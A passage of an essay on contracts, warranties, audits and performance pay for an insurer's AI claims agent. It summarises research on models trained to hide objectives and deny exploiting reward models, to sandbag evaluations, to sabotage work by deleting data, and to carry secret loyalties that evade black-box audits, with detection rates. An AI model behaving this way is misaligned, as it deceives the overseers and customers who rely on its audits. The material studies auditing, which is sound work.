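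Gilson sees the knowledge qualifier as setting how hard the seller must look for problems. A seller that rents its offices can easily check whether it has broken the lease, but finding out whether the landlord has may be expensive, so the buyer may accept a statement of what the seller already knows. Contracts often signal different levels of effort, from "to seller's knowledge" through "to the best of seller's knowledge" to a version that adds "and after diligent investigation". Gilson doubts that anyone can say which of these requires the seller to inspect the building or ask the landlord, and recommends that the contract describe the investigation itself.

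That advice is even better for AI, where "diligent investigation" could mean anything from an afternoon of testing on sample claims to a study of the model's internals. A contract could instead require 3,000 trials on claims from past storms, with the answers reviewed by people who don't know which ones came from the agent.

The comparison with leases and acquisitions has limits. Someone can usually find out whether a landlord has broken a lease, but even a good test leaves uncertainty about how likely an AI agent is to fail seriously. An acquisition warranty also mostly describes the company around the time of the sale, while a vendor's updates can change an AI agent every month.

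### Buyers who knew the promise was false

Acquisition lawyers also disagree about whether a buyer's knowledge should prevent it from claiming under a warranty. A buyer "sandbags" a seller when it learns that a warranty is false, completes the purchase anyway, and then claims compensation. *Sandbagging* (Whitehead, 2011) explains that courts traditionally required the buyer to have relied on the warranty, and a buyer that knew it was false could hardly have done so. The modern rule treats the warranty as something the buyer has paid for, so its knowledge doesn't matter. Sellers reply that it is unfair for a buyer to stay silent and claim later, and that the two sides should discuss a problem when one of them finds it.

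The parties can settle the question in the contract, but many don't. In 548 deals from 2007 to 2011, Whitehead found that roughly 45% to 55% of contracts expressly protected the buyer's right to sandbag (to claim for a breach it knew about before closing) and 40% to 50% said nothing, whatever the default rule in the state whose law governed the contract. He argues for a default rule against sandbagging, because buyers who value the right would then have to ask for it openly.

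Delaware, whose law governs many large American acquisitions, has moved the other way. *Sandbagging the Unsophisticated Seller* (2024) describes how a 2018 opinion of the state's Supreme Court cast doubt on a seemingly settled rule in favour of buyers. In 2025 a lower Delaware court addressed the issue directly in the *Dura Medic* case. According to Mondaq's *Sandbagging in Cross-Border M&A*, the court held that the seller's disclosure of a problem on a call before signing had "no bearing on the legal analysis", because a claim for breach of contract doesn't require reliance.

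Fraud claims do require it, but a more recent case, *Paragon Metals v. Smith*, has helped buyers who bring them. The founder of a car-parts maker had stated in the sale contract that he was unaware of any material changes in terms with its major customers. Two of the largest customers had told the company otherwise, according to *Del. Supreme Court* (2026), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog. The trial court held that the buyers had been "willfully blind" and so couldn't rely on the statement. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that holding on July 1, 2026, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms That Imperfect Due Diligence Does Not Bar Contractual*. A statement limited to what the seller knows can therefore still help a buyer who can prove what the seller knew.

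The sandbagging rule affects whether a pilot is worth running for the insurer. If knowledge of a fault cancels the warranty, the insurer could lose a $7.5m claim by running a pilot that reveals the storm-surge problem, so it may prefer not to look. A knowledge qualifier gives the vendor a similar reason not to look. If the warranty holds whatever the insurer knew, the insurer can test freely, but it may conceal what it finds and let the vendor pay for a failure that either company could have prevented.

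The companies could avoid both problems by requiring the insurer to report any serious fault it finds and letting it keep the warranty if it does. It would lose cover only for faults it concealed. Proving what the insurer knew would be difficult, as it usually is, although its pilot records would provide some evidence.

### When a qualifier makes sense

Gilson's strongest argument for an unqualified warranty depends on the seller knowing more than the buyer. In his example, a trade secrets claim would reduce a company's value by $1m if it succeeded. The buyer puts the chance of that at 50% and wants $500,000 off the price, while the seller puts it at 15%. By giving an unqualified warranty, the seller avoids the $500,000 discount and takes on a risk it values at $150,000, for a gain of $350,000.

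A vendor and an insurer that both put p0 at 0.10 have no such gain. If the vendor instead guesses 0.05 and the insurer 0.15, both will like a flat warranty at a price in between, but neither has better information, so the warranty is partly a bet. It still gives the vendor a reason to test and do safety work, and those benefits have to justify its price.

A small vendor that a single claim could ruin might want more than twice its expected payments of $0.44m a year to bear the risk. If it wants about 2.1 times those payments, plus the cost of its safety work, its price exceeds the $1.05m that the warranted agent is worth to the insurer, and the deal falls through. Without any warranty, the agent would still be worth about $0.28m a year to the two companies together.

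The imperfect test costs $0.2m but is worth only $0.057m for a single customer, so a vendor with one customer shouldn't run it. A flat warranty gives that vendor no reason to run it, but a loosely drafted duty of "diligent investigation" might.

A qualifier is probably best used for a part of the system that the vendor can't investigate. Small vendors told to guarantee that their agents infringe no copyright often answer that they don't control the training data of the model they built on. 何 reports a sensible compromise, in which the vendor takes responsibility for the data it used to adapt the model, the documents the agent draws on and the filters on its output, and passes on whatever indemnity its own supplier gives. The claims agent's vendor could similarly give an unqualified warranty against failures caused by its own adaptations and updates, and limit its promise about the underlying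 model to what it knows after running the agreed tests. The insurer would then need records that show which part had failed.

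## Audit rights

An audit right lets the insurer inspect or test the vendor's model, records or practices, either itself or through a third party. The insurer may want to learn about the model, for example whether the agent misreads storm-surge clauses. It may also want to check that the vendor did the promised safety work, because a vendor that expects a check has a reason to do it.

Learning about a model's risk is worth paying for only if the result could change what the companies do. That is why even a useful test before deployment was worth only $0.057m to a single customer. But a check for neglect can be worth its cost even if it never finds any, provided the vendor knew beforehand that it might be checked.

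Penalties suit audits that check whether the vendor neglected its work much better than audits that study the model. A diligent vendor may still have the riskier kind of model, so a fault is weak evidence of neglect. A vendor that must pay whenever an auditor finds a fault will also want auditors to see as little as possible. The contract should probably penalize the vendor for skipping required work, and call for repair or withdrawal in response to a newly found fault.

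### How often to audit

Suppose the contract has no warranty, so the insurer bears the whole $10m loss and does its efficient share of the safety work. The vendor promises to do as much safety work as it would have done under the 75% warranty (v = 0.0375), at a cost of $0.141m a year. Its only reason to keep this promise is the penalty it pays if an audit shows that it skipped the work.

Let q be the chance of an audit in any year, d the detection rate (here, the chance that an audit exposes a vendor that skipped the work), K the penalty and c the cost the vendor saves by neglect. A neglectful vendor saves c and expects to pay q × d × K, so it does the work if

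q·d·K ≥ c

If the penalty is a refund of the $0.5m fee and audits catch neglect 60% of the time, each audit costs a neglectful vendor $0.3m on average. The insurer then has to audit 47% of the time (0.141/0.3) to deter neglect. If the detection rate is 20%, even an audit every year costs the vendor only $0.1m on average, less than the $0.141m it saves through neglect. With this penalty, audits can't deter neglect at any detection rate below about 28%.

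If each audit costs $0.05m, auditing 47% of the time costs about $0.023m a year. The companies' total cost, including audits, is about $0.706m, slightly less than the $0.729m under the best warranty. The total is lower because the insurer does its full share of the work. Requiring the vendor to do the benchmark amount (v = 0.05) would not reduce the total further, because the insurer would then have to audit 83% of the time.

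Mistaken findings weaken the vendor's incentive to do the work. If audits also wrongly find fault with diligent vendors at a rate f, doing the work lowers an audited vendor's chance of a penalty by only d − f, and the condition becomes q·(d − f)·K ≥ c. With f at 10%, the insurer must audit 56% of the time. A diligent vendor would also want about $0.028m a year more in fees to cover undeserved penalties.

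Partial neglect is harder to deter. A vendor that stops at 80% of the promised risk reduction saves about $0.051m, because the last part of the work is the most expensive. If an audit has only a 20% chance of catching the shortfall, auditing 47% of the time gives the vendor an expected loss of about $0.047m. That is less than it saves, so it still gains by stopping early.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) finds a related effect in a model of privacy audits. A regulator checks whether an AI company has removed people's data from a trained model, which statistical tests can show only with some probability. Removal makes the trained model perform worse, so the company does it less thoroughly as requests increase. Less thorough removal is easier to detect, so the regulator can inspect less.

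### When the insurer would rather not audit

By the time of the audit, the vendor has already done the work or skipped it. An insurer confident that the vendor did the work would save $0.05m by cancelling the audit. The vendor can foresee this, so it has little reason to believe a bare promise to audit 47% of the time.

Suppose the insurer receives the penalty. If a share n of vendors neglect their work, an audit brings in n × $0.3m on average, which covers its cost only if n is at least one in six. If n were lower, insurers would stop auditing and neglect would become profitable. If n were higher, insurers would audit every year and neglect would become unprofitable. In equilibrium, about one vendor in six neglects its work and insurers audit 47% of the time.

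That neglect raises the companies' average total cost from $0.706m to $0.745m, which is higher than under the warranty. So in this example, auditing is better than a warranty only if the insurer can commit to auditing.

A larger penalty reduces both auditing and neglect. With a $2m penalty, insurers audit about 12% of the time and about 4% of vendors neglect their work. But the penalty has to go to the insurer. If it went to a charity, the insurer would gain nothing from an audit and wouldn't carry one out.

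The insurer could make its promise credible by paying an outside auditor in advance to inspect in randomly chosen years. Lin and colleagues prove that a regulator gets better value by announcing how intensively it will inspect than by keeping this secret. The announcement binds the regulator, and the company adjusts its work accordingly. In their simulations, the company gained too.

### Deciding what to verify

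In Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly state verification, a lender has to pay to find out how a borrower's project went. If the lender never checked, the borrower would always claim that it couldn't repay. Under certain assumptions, the best contract is ordinary debt, in which the borrower owes a fixed sum and the lender investigates only if the borrower defaults.

Allowing an audit only when a party asks for money suits warranty claims well. The insurer holds the claims files and knows how many refusals were wrong, so the vendor needs a right to audit the insurer only when the insurer makes a warranty claim. The same rule does not suit safety work, because diligent and neglectful vendors both report that they did it, and the insurer cannot use their reports to decide when to audit.

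Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that random audits can deter lying more cheaply than auditing every time, because a moderate chance of a large enough penalty is sufficient. In their model, rewarding people whom an audit finds to have been honest also helps.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) applies similar reasoning to an agency that can check only some applications for benefits. The audit rate needed to deter a false claim rises with what the applicant would gain and falls as the penalty grows. Das and colleagues assume that applicants who are indifferent between honesty and lying will do whichever is worse for the agency. An exactly optimal policy may then not exist, because the agency must audit at slightly above the threshold rate and a smaller margin is always cheaper. The insurer should likewise audit slightly more than 47% of the time.

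The insurer also has some free evidence, such as complaints from policyholders, and could save expensive audits for when complaints rise. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, studies this kind of contract, where a customer sees a cheap signal of quality and can pay for a second opinion. In its main example, a company buying AI-written code can check at almost no cost whether the code compiles, and can pay a programmer to read it.

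Second opinions can use up all the gains from a deal. In one example, good work is worth 2 to the customer and costs the supplier 1, but the free signal is uninformative and an inspection costs 1. The customer has to inspect to get good work, which leaves the customer with no gain.

If the customer pays bonuses for passing random inspections, no best contract exists, because the customer can always save a little more by inspecting less often and promising a larger bonus. Suppose inspections are perfect and the insurer wants to cover the vendor's $0.141m of work with a bonus. The bonus has to be $1.41m if the insurer inspects 10% of the time and $14.1m if it inspects 1% of the time. The expected bonus is $0.141m either way, but the expected cost of inspecting falls from $5,000 to $500.

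Garbuz and colleagues show that this is solved if the customer either cannot commit to an inspection probability or cannot pay more after an inspection than it would have without one. The second restriction seems more practical for AI, since a vendor would have good reason to doubt a promise of $14.1m, and a refund of the fee already satisfies the restriction.

### How well auditors find planted faults

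The detection rates so far have been hypothetical. Researchers estimate real rates by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Anthropic researchers in 2025 trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. They then trained it to exploit these flaws and to deny doing so when questioned. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

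*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people with differing access investigated a model with a hidden objective, and three of them found it. The result is encouraging, but an insurer can infer little about the detection rate to expect from only four teams and one model.

People can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI auditors that could. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Agents often fixated on an early guess, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internals and for searching its training data were key to success. (Anthropic developed the agents on the same model it tested them on, so these rates may be too high for other models.)

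AuditBench is a much broader test, consisting of 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a bias towards Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to confess, then had an AI investigator examine each one 16 times with each set of tools. The investigator succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

Using these success rates as d in the claims example, with the $0.5m penalty, gives the following audit frequencies.

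| AuditBench condition | Success rate | How often the insurer must audit |
|---|---|---|
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 48% |
| Ordinary chat only, all models | 35.5% | 79% |
| Average over tools, hardest group of models | 22.2% | No frequency is enough |

With the best tool, a second AI wrote many varied openings and the model under test continued them as plain text. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. These models had learned their behaviour from example conversations instead of documents describing it, and received the stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which group a commercial model would resemble.

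The table is only a rough guide. Researchers had planted a behaviour in every AuditBench model, so the success rates don't measure false accusations. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, and current models would probably do better. But the vendor's agent may also be more capable than the Llama 3.3 model used in the main tests, and its faults might be more diffuse than a planted behaviour.

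False accusations were a serious problem in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave auditors five models, some of which concealed their abilities in evaluations. Without permission to train the models, the auditors classified one correctly, missing one that was concealing its abilities and accusing all three that weren't. With training allowed, they classified two correctly. Penalties based on such findings could give the vendor no useful incentive, since the honest models were at least as likely to fail. However, the team that built the models had designed some of the honest ones to look suspicious, which an honest vendor would have no reason to do.

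Auditors did much better when the fault was blatant. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's own work, for example by deleting data, but not to hide it. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts for each of these models and for each of two harmless ones. A researcher then had two hours to sort the five into saboteurs and harmless models, and classified them all correctly.

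On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, it had usually flagged the right transcripts but lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The researcher found that evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. An insurer that receives only a summary report could therefore miss something the auditor had already found.

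None of these experiments measured how often auditors notice skipped safety work. A missing test log may be much easier to find than a hidden objective, but a forged log may be hard to recognise. The experiments are better evidence of what an audit can reveal about a model than of how well audits deter vendors from skipping safety work.

### Outputs, logs and internal access

An audit clause should specify what the auditor can see, because a right to "audit the system" could mean very different things.

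| Access | What the auditor can do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send the agent test claims and score its decisions | Faults the test claims don't trigger; whether the vendor did its own tests |
| Logs | Check dated test results, incident reports and past decisions | Anything the vendor didn't record, or recorded falsely |
| Internal access | Search the training data, examine activity inside the model, train copies of it, interview staff | Faults that present methods can't recognise |

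Auditors with access only to outputs can measure common errors, but they often miss narrow faults. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour one politician's interests in certain harmful conversations and behave normally otherwise. Fixed tests detected this 0% of the time when the auditor didn't know whom the model favoured. Even when the auditor knew the politician's name, no method succeeded more than 17% of the time on any model.

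Checking the training data worked better. When an eighth of the data was planted, five of the seven examples that an AI monitor rated most suspicious were planted. When a thirty-second was planted, one of the three rated most suspicious was. The samples are tiny, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could disguise the data. A vendor that built the claims agent on another company's model may also have no training data to show.

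The insurer can make tests of the agent's outputs more realistic by supplying policy wordings and claims files that only it has. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports the effect of giving an automated auditor the instructions, tool descriptions and code from real deployments. The average realism score, which measures how hard it is to tell an audit from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of the misbehaviour being tested for did not change significantly, so more realistic tests don't necessarily find more faults. Realism still matters for a model that might behave differently when it recognises a test.

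Access to the vendor's logs is probably the most useful kind of access for deterring neglect, because the insurer can mostly rely on records to check whether the vendor ran 3,000 test claims before its March update. The vendor writes those records, so it could alter them after a failure. To make later changes detectable, the contract could require the vendor to send the insurer a hash of each test record on the day it creates the record. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and recomputing it gives a different code if anyone has edited the file. Sending only the hash would protect the vendor's secrets, but it couldn't show that the vendor recorded the tests honestly in the first place.

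The evidence that access to a model's internals helps auditors is mixed. In AuditBench, tools that read a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one relatively easy group of models. On the hardest group, they did 3.8 percentage points worse than ordinary chat. Sometimes the investigator had the evidence but couldn't interpret it. One tool picked up signs of programming-contest problems inside a model that faked solutions to such problems, but the investigator asked the model only generic coding questions. Internal access therefore seems most valuable to specialists, and an insurer's own staff would probably gain little from it.

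*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels, but an auditor at the highest level could rule out any significant deception by the company. The paper calls the lowest level the peak of current practice, recommends the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and considers the top two infeasible for now. A contract shouldn't promise that an audit will rule out deception, because no auditor can yet do that.

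### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A skilled auditor with good access may still have a reason to report what the vendor wants. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher.

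For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully and falsely passed far fewer plants. The plants then reduced their emissions. This is the most important result for the insurer because it means honest auditing changed what the audited firms did.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect was due to who chose or paid the auditor. Auditors' work may also be harder to check when they audit AI. A second team can remeasure the smoke from a chimney, but two teams examining a model can honestly disagree about whether it has a hidden fault. Repeat checks would work better for claims such as "the vendor ran these tests on this date".

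If a compromised auditor conceals half of the neglect it finds, the detection rate d falls from 60% to 30% and the insurer has to audit 94% of the time instead of 47%. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditors and the AI industry. They also want urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay for the audit. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI models and might benefit from more auditing, but here they argue for limits on their own industry.

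### Vendors' objections and a shared audit

Vendors have sensible reasons to refuse broad audit rights. An auditor with internal access could learn training methods that competitors would pay for. Each additional person with access to the weights makes theft more likely, and an audit report describing how to trigger a fault could help an attacker. A vendor with hundreds of customers also can't let each one send inspectors.

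Other industries deal with similar concerns about secrecy. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. They suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on the vendor's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI summarise material too sensitive to share. (The summary would need checking, given how much evidence Anthropic's automated auditor lost in its own summaries.)

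When a vendor has many customers, the best arrangement is one independent audit shared by all of them. Suppose twenty insurers use the agent and the vendor does the promised safety work once for all of them. If each insurer audited as often as it would need to if it were the only customer, the vendor would host nine or ten audits a year, at a total cost of about $470,000. One shared audit a year would cost $50,000, or $2,500 per insurer.

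Sharing also makes weak audits more useful. If one adverse finding counts under all twenty contracts, the vendor faces twenty penalties for saving $0.141m once. Even at a detection rate of 20%, a yearly audit would deter neglect if the vendor had to refund each customer about $35,000. A single insurer couldn't deter neglect at that detection rate even if the vendor had to refund the whole fee.

A mistaken finding would also affect all twenty customers, so the vendor should have a chance to correct factual errors before the auditor reports. All the customers would depend on one auditor's skill and honesty. If the vendor chose and paid that auditor, the arrangement would closely resemble the original one in Gujarat. Each contract could instead require an equal contribution to a common fund, with an outside body assigning the auditor. The fixed contribution would also stop insurers from leaving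 the cost to one another.

OpenAI already shares a yearly security audit with its customers, and a similar report could cover the vendor's safety tests and incident handling. It couldn't cover the agent's performance on one insurer's policies, so the insurer should keep a narrower right to test the agent on the insurer's own claims and see its account logs. Most vendors would accept that more readily than a visit to their offices, although a buyer as large as the US government can ask to run broader tests itself.

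Updates limit how long an audit stays useful. Brundage and colleagues point out that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. They also recommend periodic reviews of slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring in between. For the claims agent, that monitoring could include continuously scoring its outputs.

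### Audit rights that nobody uses

Many audit clauses probably go unused until something goes wrong. If the vendor correctly expects this, the probability of an earlier audit, q, is zero and the penalty has no effect, however large.

An audit right that is never used can be worse than none if the insurer relies on it. Suppose the insurer pays the usual $0.5m fee because it believes the audit clause will make the vendor do the promised work. The insurer expects to gain about $0.16m a year, but it loses about $0.22m if the vendor does nothing. Because failures are rare, the insurer would probably renew the contract several times before it had reason to suspect anything.

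*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models how a vendor can meet every visible requirement while doing less safety work. In the model, the vendor chooses how open to inspection it will be and how much harm to prevent, and the buyer then decides how closely to monitor it. The buyer requires a minimum level of openness, which the vendor meets but doesn't exceed. If switching to another vendor is expensive, the buyer has less use for evidence of a problem, so it monitors less and the vendor does less to prevent harm.

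In a worked example with invented figures, the chance of harm is 60% without safety work. It falls only to 37% when switching vendors is expensive and there is no independent auditor, and to 27% when switching is easier. Adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero, but this generously assumes that the audits expose the vendor to penalties at least as large as the harm it causes, much as a full warranty would. A yearly audit with a 20% detection rate would reduce the risk far less.

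The insurer is less likely to neglect its audit right if audits happen by default. The contract could name the auditor, include the audit's cost in the fee and let the auditor choose the dates, so that neither company has to decide each year whether to begin. It could also suspend the agent's authority to refuse large claims if eighteen months pass without an audit, which would give both companies a reason to notice an overdue one.

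## Paying for measured performance

An audit covers only the model the vendor is running at the time. A month later, the vendor could send half of the insurer's claims to a cheaper model, and most of the answers would look the same. Economists and computer scientists have designed contracts for this problem in which the buyer scores the outputs and pays according to the scores, without having to prove what the vendor did.

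### Silent substitution

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes model substitution, in which a vendor bills for one model but answers some or all requests with another. The substitute may be a smaller model or a quantised copy of the promised one, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and computing. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of quantised copies from that of the originals, but the classifiers did no better than chance. A vendor can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the promised model.

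Model substitution does seem to happen among unauthorised resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited three "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without permission. Of the 24 model connections they checked, 11 failed a fingerprint test of the model's identity. One Google model answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Anonymous individuals run most such services, so these figures are weak evidence about established vendors.

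Tests for detecting model substitution are improving. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes one that measures how surprising each answer would be if the promised model had written it. When a vendor used a different model for 10% of answers, the test detected this from 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test almost never detected it. The tester also needs a copy of the promised model's weights, which an insurer buying a closed model won't have. Honest hosts also change a model's settings without saying so, so an unusual pattern of answers would be weak evidence before an arbitrator.

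### Paying by score

Most model vendors charge by the token (a word or part of one), so they earn the same fee whichever model they use. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) proposes paying according to an automated quality score instead. The buyer doesn't need to know the vendor's exact costs, only an upper limit on what the vendor could save by substituting a cheaper model. For one set of conversational tasks, the best contract that never paid less for a higher score had three payment levels: nothing for a poor answer, a fixed sum for an ordinary one and more for an exceptional one.

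Good scoring can be expensive. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) limits the cost with the kind of two-stage check already described for audits, in which a thorough check follows only certain results from a cheap one.

Some vendors already charge by result. OpenAI has begun to let some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. TechRadar's *Zendesk links AI pricing to verified resolution outcomes* reports that Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, charges only for enquiries its AI resolves. But "resolved" has no common definition. *AI成果計價遇測量困境 業界籲建立明確標準* (葉安庭, 2026) reports that Zendesk counts an enquiry as resolved after 72 hours of silence from the customer, which would include an enquiry from a policyholder who gives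 up after a wrongful refusal.

### When the buyer can leave at any time

The contracts of 2024 and early 2026 assume both sides know how long the arrangement will last. But buyers of AI services can usually cancel, and they often do so because of the results they have seen. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this freedom can remove the vendor's incentive to use the better model.

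In their set-up, the vendor secretly chooses between two models. The buyer sees only whether each task succeeds, and settles payment when it leaves. The figures come from a public leaderboard of coding agents. The promised model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeds with probability 0.61 and costs $27.03 per task to run. The cheaper one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeds with probability 0.50 and costs $8.05.

If the buyer pays a fixed sum per success and leaves after the first one, as a customer with a single hard problem might, the vendor receives exactly one payment whichever model it uses. On average, the promised model needs about 1.64 attempts, at a total cost of $44.31, while the cheap model needs two, at $16.10. The vendor saves about $28 by cheating, and a larger payment wouldn't change that.

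A buyer could instead pay only for an unbroken run of successes. The promised model is about seven times as likely as the cheap one to succeed ten times in a row. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) explains that when a vendor has only two options, the cheapest contract pays only for the outcome that is the strongest evidence of the promised one. That outcome is complete success if the number of tasks is fixed. But if the buyer leaves after the first failure, the record always ends in a failure, so the vendor is never paid. The vendor then expects to lose $69.31 with the promised model and $16.10 with the cheap one, so it again uses the cheap one.

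### Payment by likelihood ratio

In the solution by Velasevic and colleagues, the buyer's final payment depends on the whole record of successes and failures. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that record if the vendor used the cheap model, divided by its probability if the vendor used the promised one. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.50/0.61, or 0.82, and each failure multiplies it by 0.50/0.39, or 1.28. When the buyer leaves, it pays a fixed sum if the ratio is 1 or less and nothing otherwise.

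| Task | Result | Running ratio | Payment if the buyer leaves now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0.82 | Yes |
| 2 | Failure | 1.05 | No |
| 3 | Success | 0.86 | Yes |
| 4 | Success | 0.71 | Yes |
| 5 | Failure | 0.91 | Yes |
| 6 | Failure | 1.16 | No |

With these two models, the rule amounts to paying if at least 55.5% of the tasks so far have succeeded. The ratio determines whether the vendor earns the sum but doesn't change the amount.

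A ratio below 1 means that the record is more likely with the promised model. Paying for exactly those records therefore gives a vendor that uses the promised model a better chance of payment, whatever rule the buyer follows for leaving. The sum must then be large enough that

sum × (chance of payment with the promised model − chance with the cheap one) ≥ extra cost of the promised model

If the buyer leaves after its first success, the vendor earns the sum only by succeeding on the first task. The vendor can raise its chance of doing so from 50% to 61% at an extra cost of $28.21, so the sum has to be at least $256. If the buyer leaves after its first failure, the vendor needs at least two successes before that failure. It can raise its chance from 25% to 37% at an extra cost of $53.21, so the sum has to be at least $436. The contract sets the sum at the largest amount that any permitted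 exit rule requires. Velasevic and colleagues prove that no contract with a lower maximum payment would work under all of those rules.

This protection is expensive. A buyer that pays $436 and leaves after the first failure spends about $162 on average for work that costs the vendor $69. The sum also grows with the length of the contract, because the vendor can save more by cheating on a longer contract, while the difference between the two chances can't exceed 100%. A contract that might run for 200 tasks before settlement needs a sum of at least $3,800.

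The strict cutoff of 1 can also leave honest vendors unpaid. A vendor that uses the promised model but fails the first task is already above the cutoff, and the buyer could leave then and pay nothing. Raising the cutoff to 20 limits an honest vendor's chance of going unpaid to 5%, however the buyer decides when to leave, but it also increases the required sum.

To set that sum, the parties need both models' success rates and costs. The leaderboard tested its agents on only 50 tasks, so a gap of 11 percentage points could easily be chance. A buyer that knows only the promised success rate can use a version of the test from Velasevic and colleagues, but calculating the smallest sufficient payment still requires the other figures. A vendor may also have cheap models that the drafters didn't consider. In one trial, a contract designed to deter substitution of a single Claude model also deterred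 substitution of every other Claude model on the leaderboard. In an invented example, though, deterring one substitute didn't guarantee deterring another that was both less accurate and more expensive.

### Rare failures

A vendor that neglects safety work is in some ways like one that substitutes a cheaper model, since both save money and deliver something worse. The likelihood ratio could in principle detect both, but the number of observations it needs makes this difficult.

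Suppose the vendor promised a failure rate of r and the true rate is s. The average evidence from one use is

D = s × ln(s/r) + (1 − s) × ln((1 − s)/(1 − r))

*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that any test with at most a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest vendor needs at least ln(20)/D uses on average to detect the higher rate. The 5% limit corresponds to evidence of 20 to 1. If a claims handler checks every result at $10 each, the minimum costs are as follows:

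| True rate and promised rate | Average uses needed | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | 770 | $7,700 |
| 2 and 1 per 1,000 | 7,700 | $77,000 |
| 2 and 1 per million | 7.8 million | $78m |

Each row involves about 15 failures, which take longer to accumulate when they are rare. The 3/n bound gives smaller numbers because it only rules out high failure rates after a record with no failures. The theorem also assumes independent observations, but claims caused by the same storm or faulty update are not independent.

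Performance is harder to measure in the claims example because it produces only one observation a year. If a vendor has done no safety work, the yearly risk of a serious failure is 8.3% instead of 3.3%. Gathering 20-to-1 evidence of this would take at least 108 customer-years on average and about nine serious failures, each costing $10m.

A contract can deter neglect without anyone having to prove it. The insurer could pay the vendor a bonus for each year without a serious failure, but the bonus would have to be $5m, for an agent worth $1.2m. It would have to be that large because the vendor's work costs $0.25m and raises the chance of such a year by only five percentage points.

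The bonus is so large because contracts of this kind only let money pass from buyer to vendor. A warranty under which the vendor pays $5m after a failure creates the same incentive, and a diligent vendor would expect it to cost only about $0.17m a year, which the fee could cover. (Either arrangement deters only complete neglect. As with any warranty for half the loss, a vendor that can do part of the work would stop at half the efficient amount.)

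### The multitask problem

Paying a vendor by a score that covers only part of its work can make an agent less safe, even if the score is cheap and accurate. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test results. Critics expect this to make teachers spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity and creative thinking.

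Suppose the vendor divides its effort between scored work, such as speed and accuracy on routine claims, and unscored work, such as looking for rare failures. If the vendor is risk-neutral and would do some unscored work anyway, the formula in Holmstrom and Milgrom reduces to

best bonus = B₁ − k × B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the buyer of a little more scored and unscored work, and k is the amount of unscored work that each extra unit of scored work displaces. If an hour of scored work is worth $300 and displaces half an hour of unscored work worth $500 an hour, the bonus should be only $50. If it displaces 36 minutes or more, there should be no bonus at all.

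Work on measured performance can also improve safety. Better logging, for example, might improve routine accuracy and make rare faults easier to find. In that case, k is negative and the bonus should exceed $300. Whether performance pay harms safety therefore depends largely on whether the two kinds of work compete for the same engineers and computing time. I know of no measurement of this for AI vendors.

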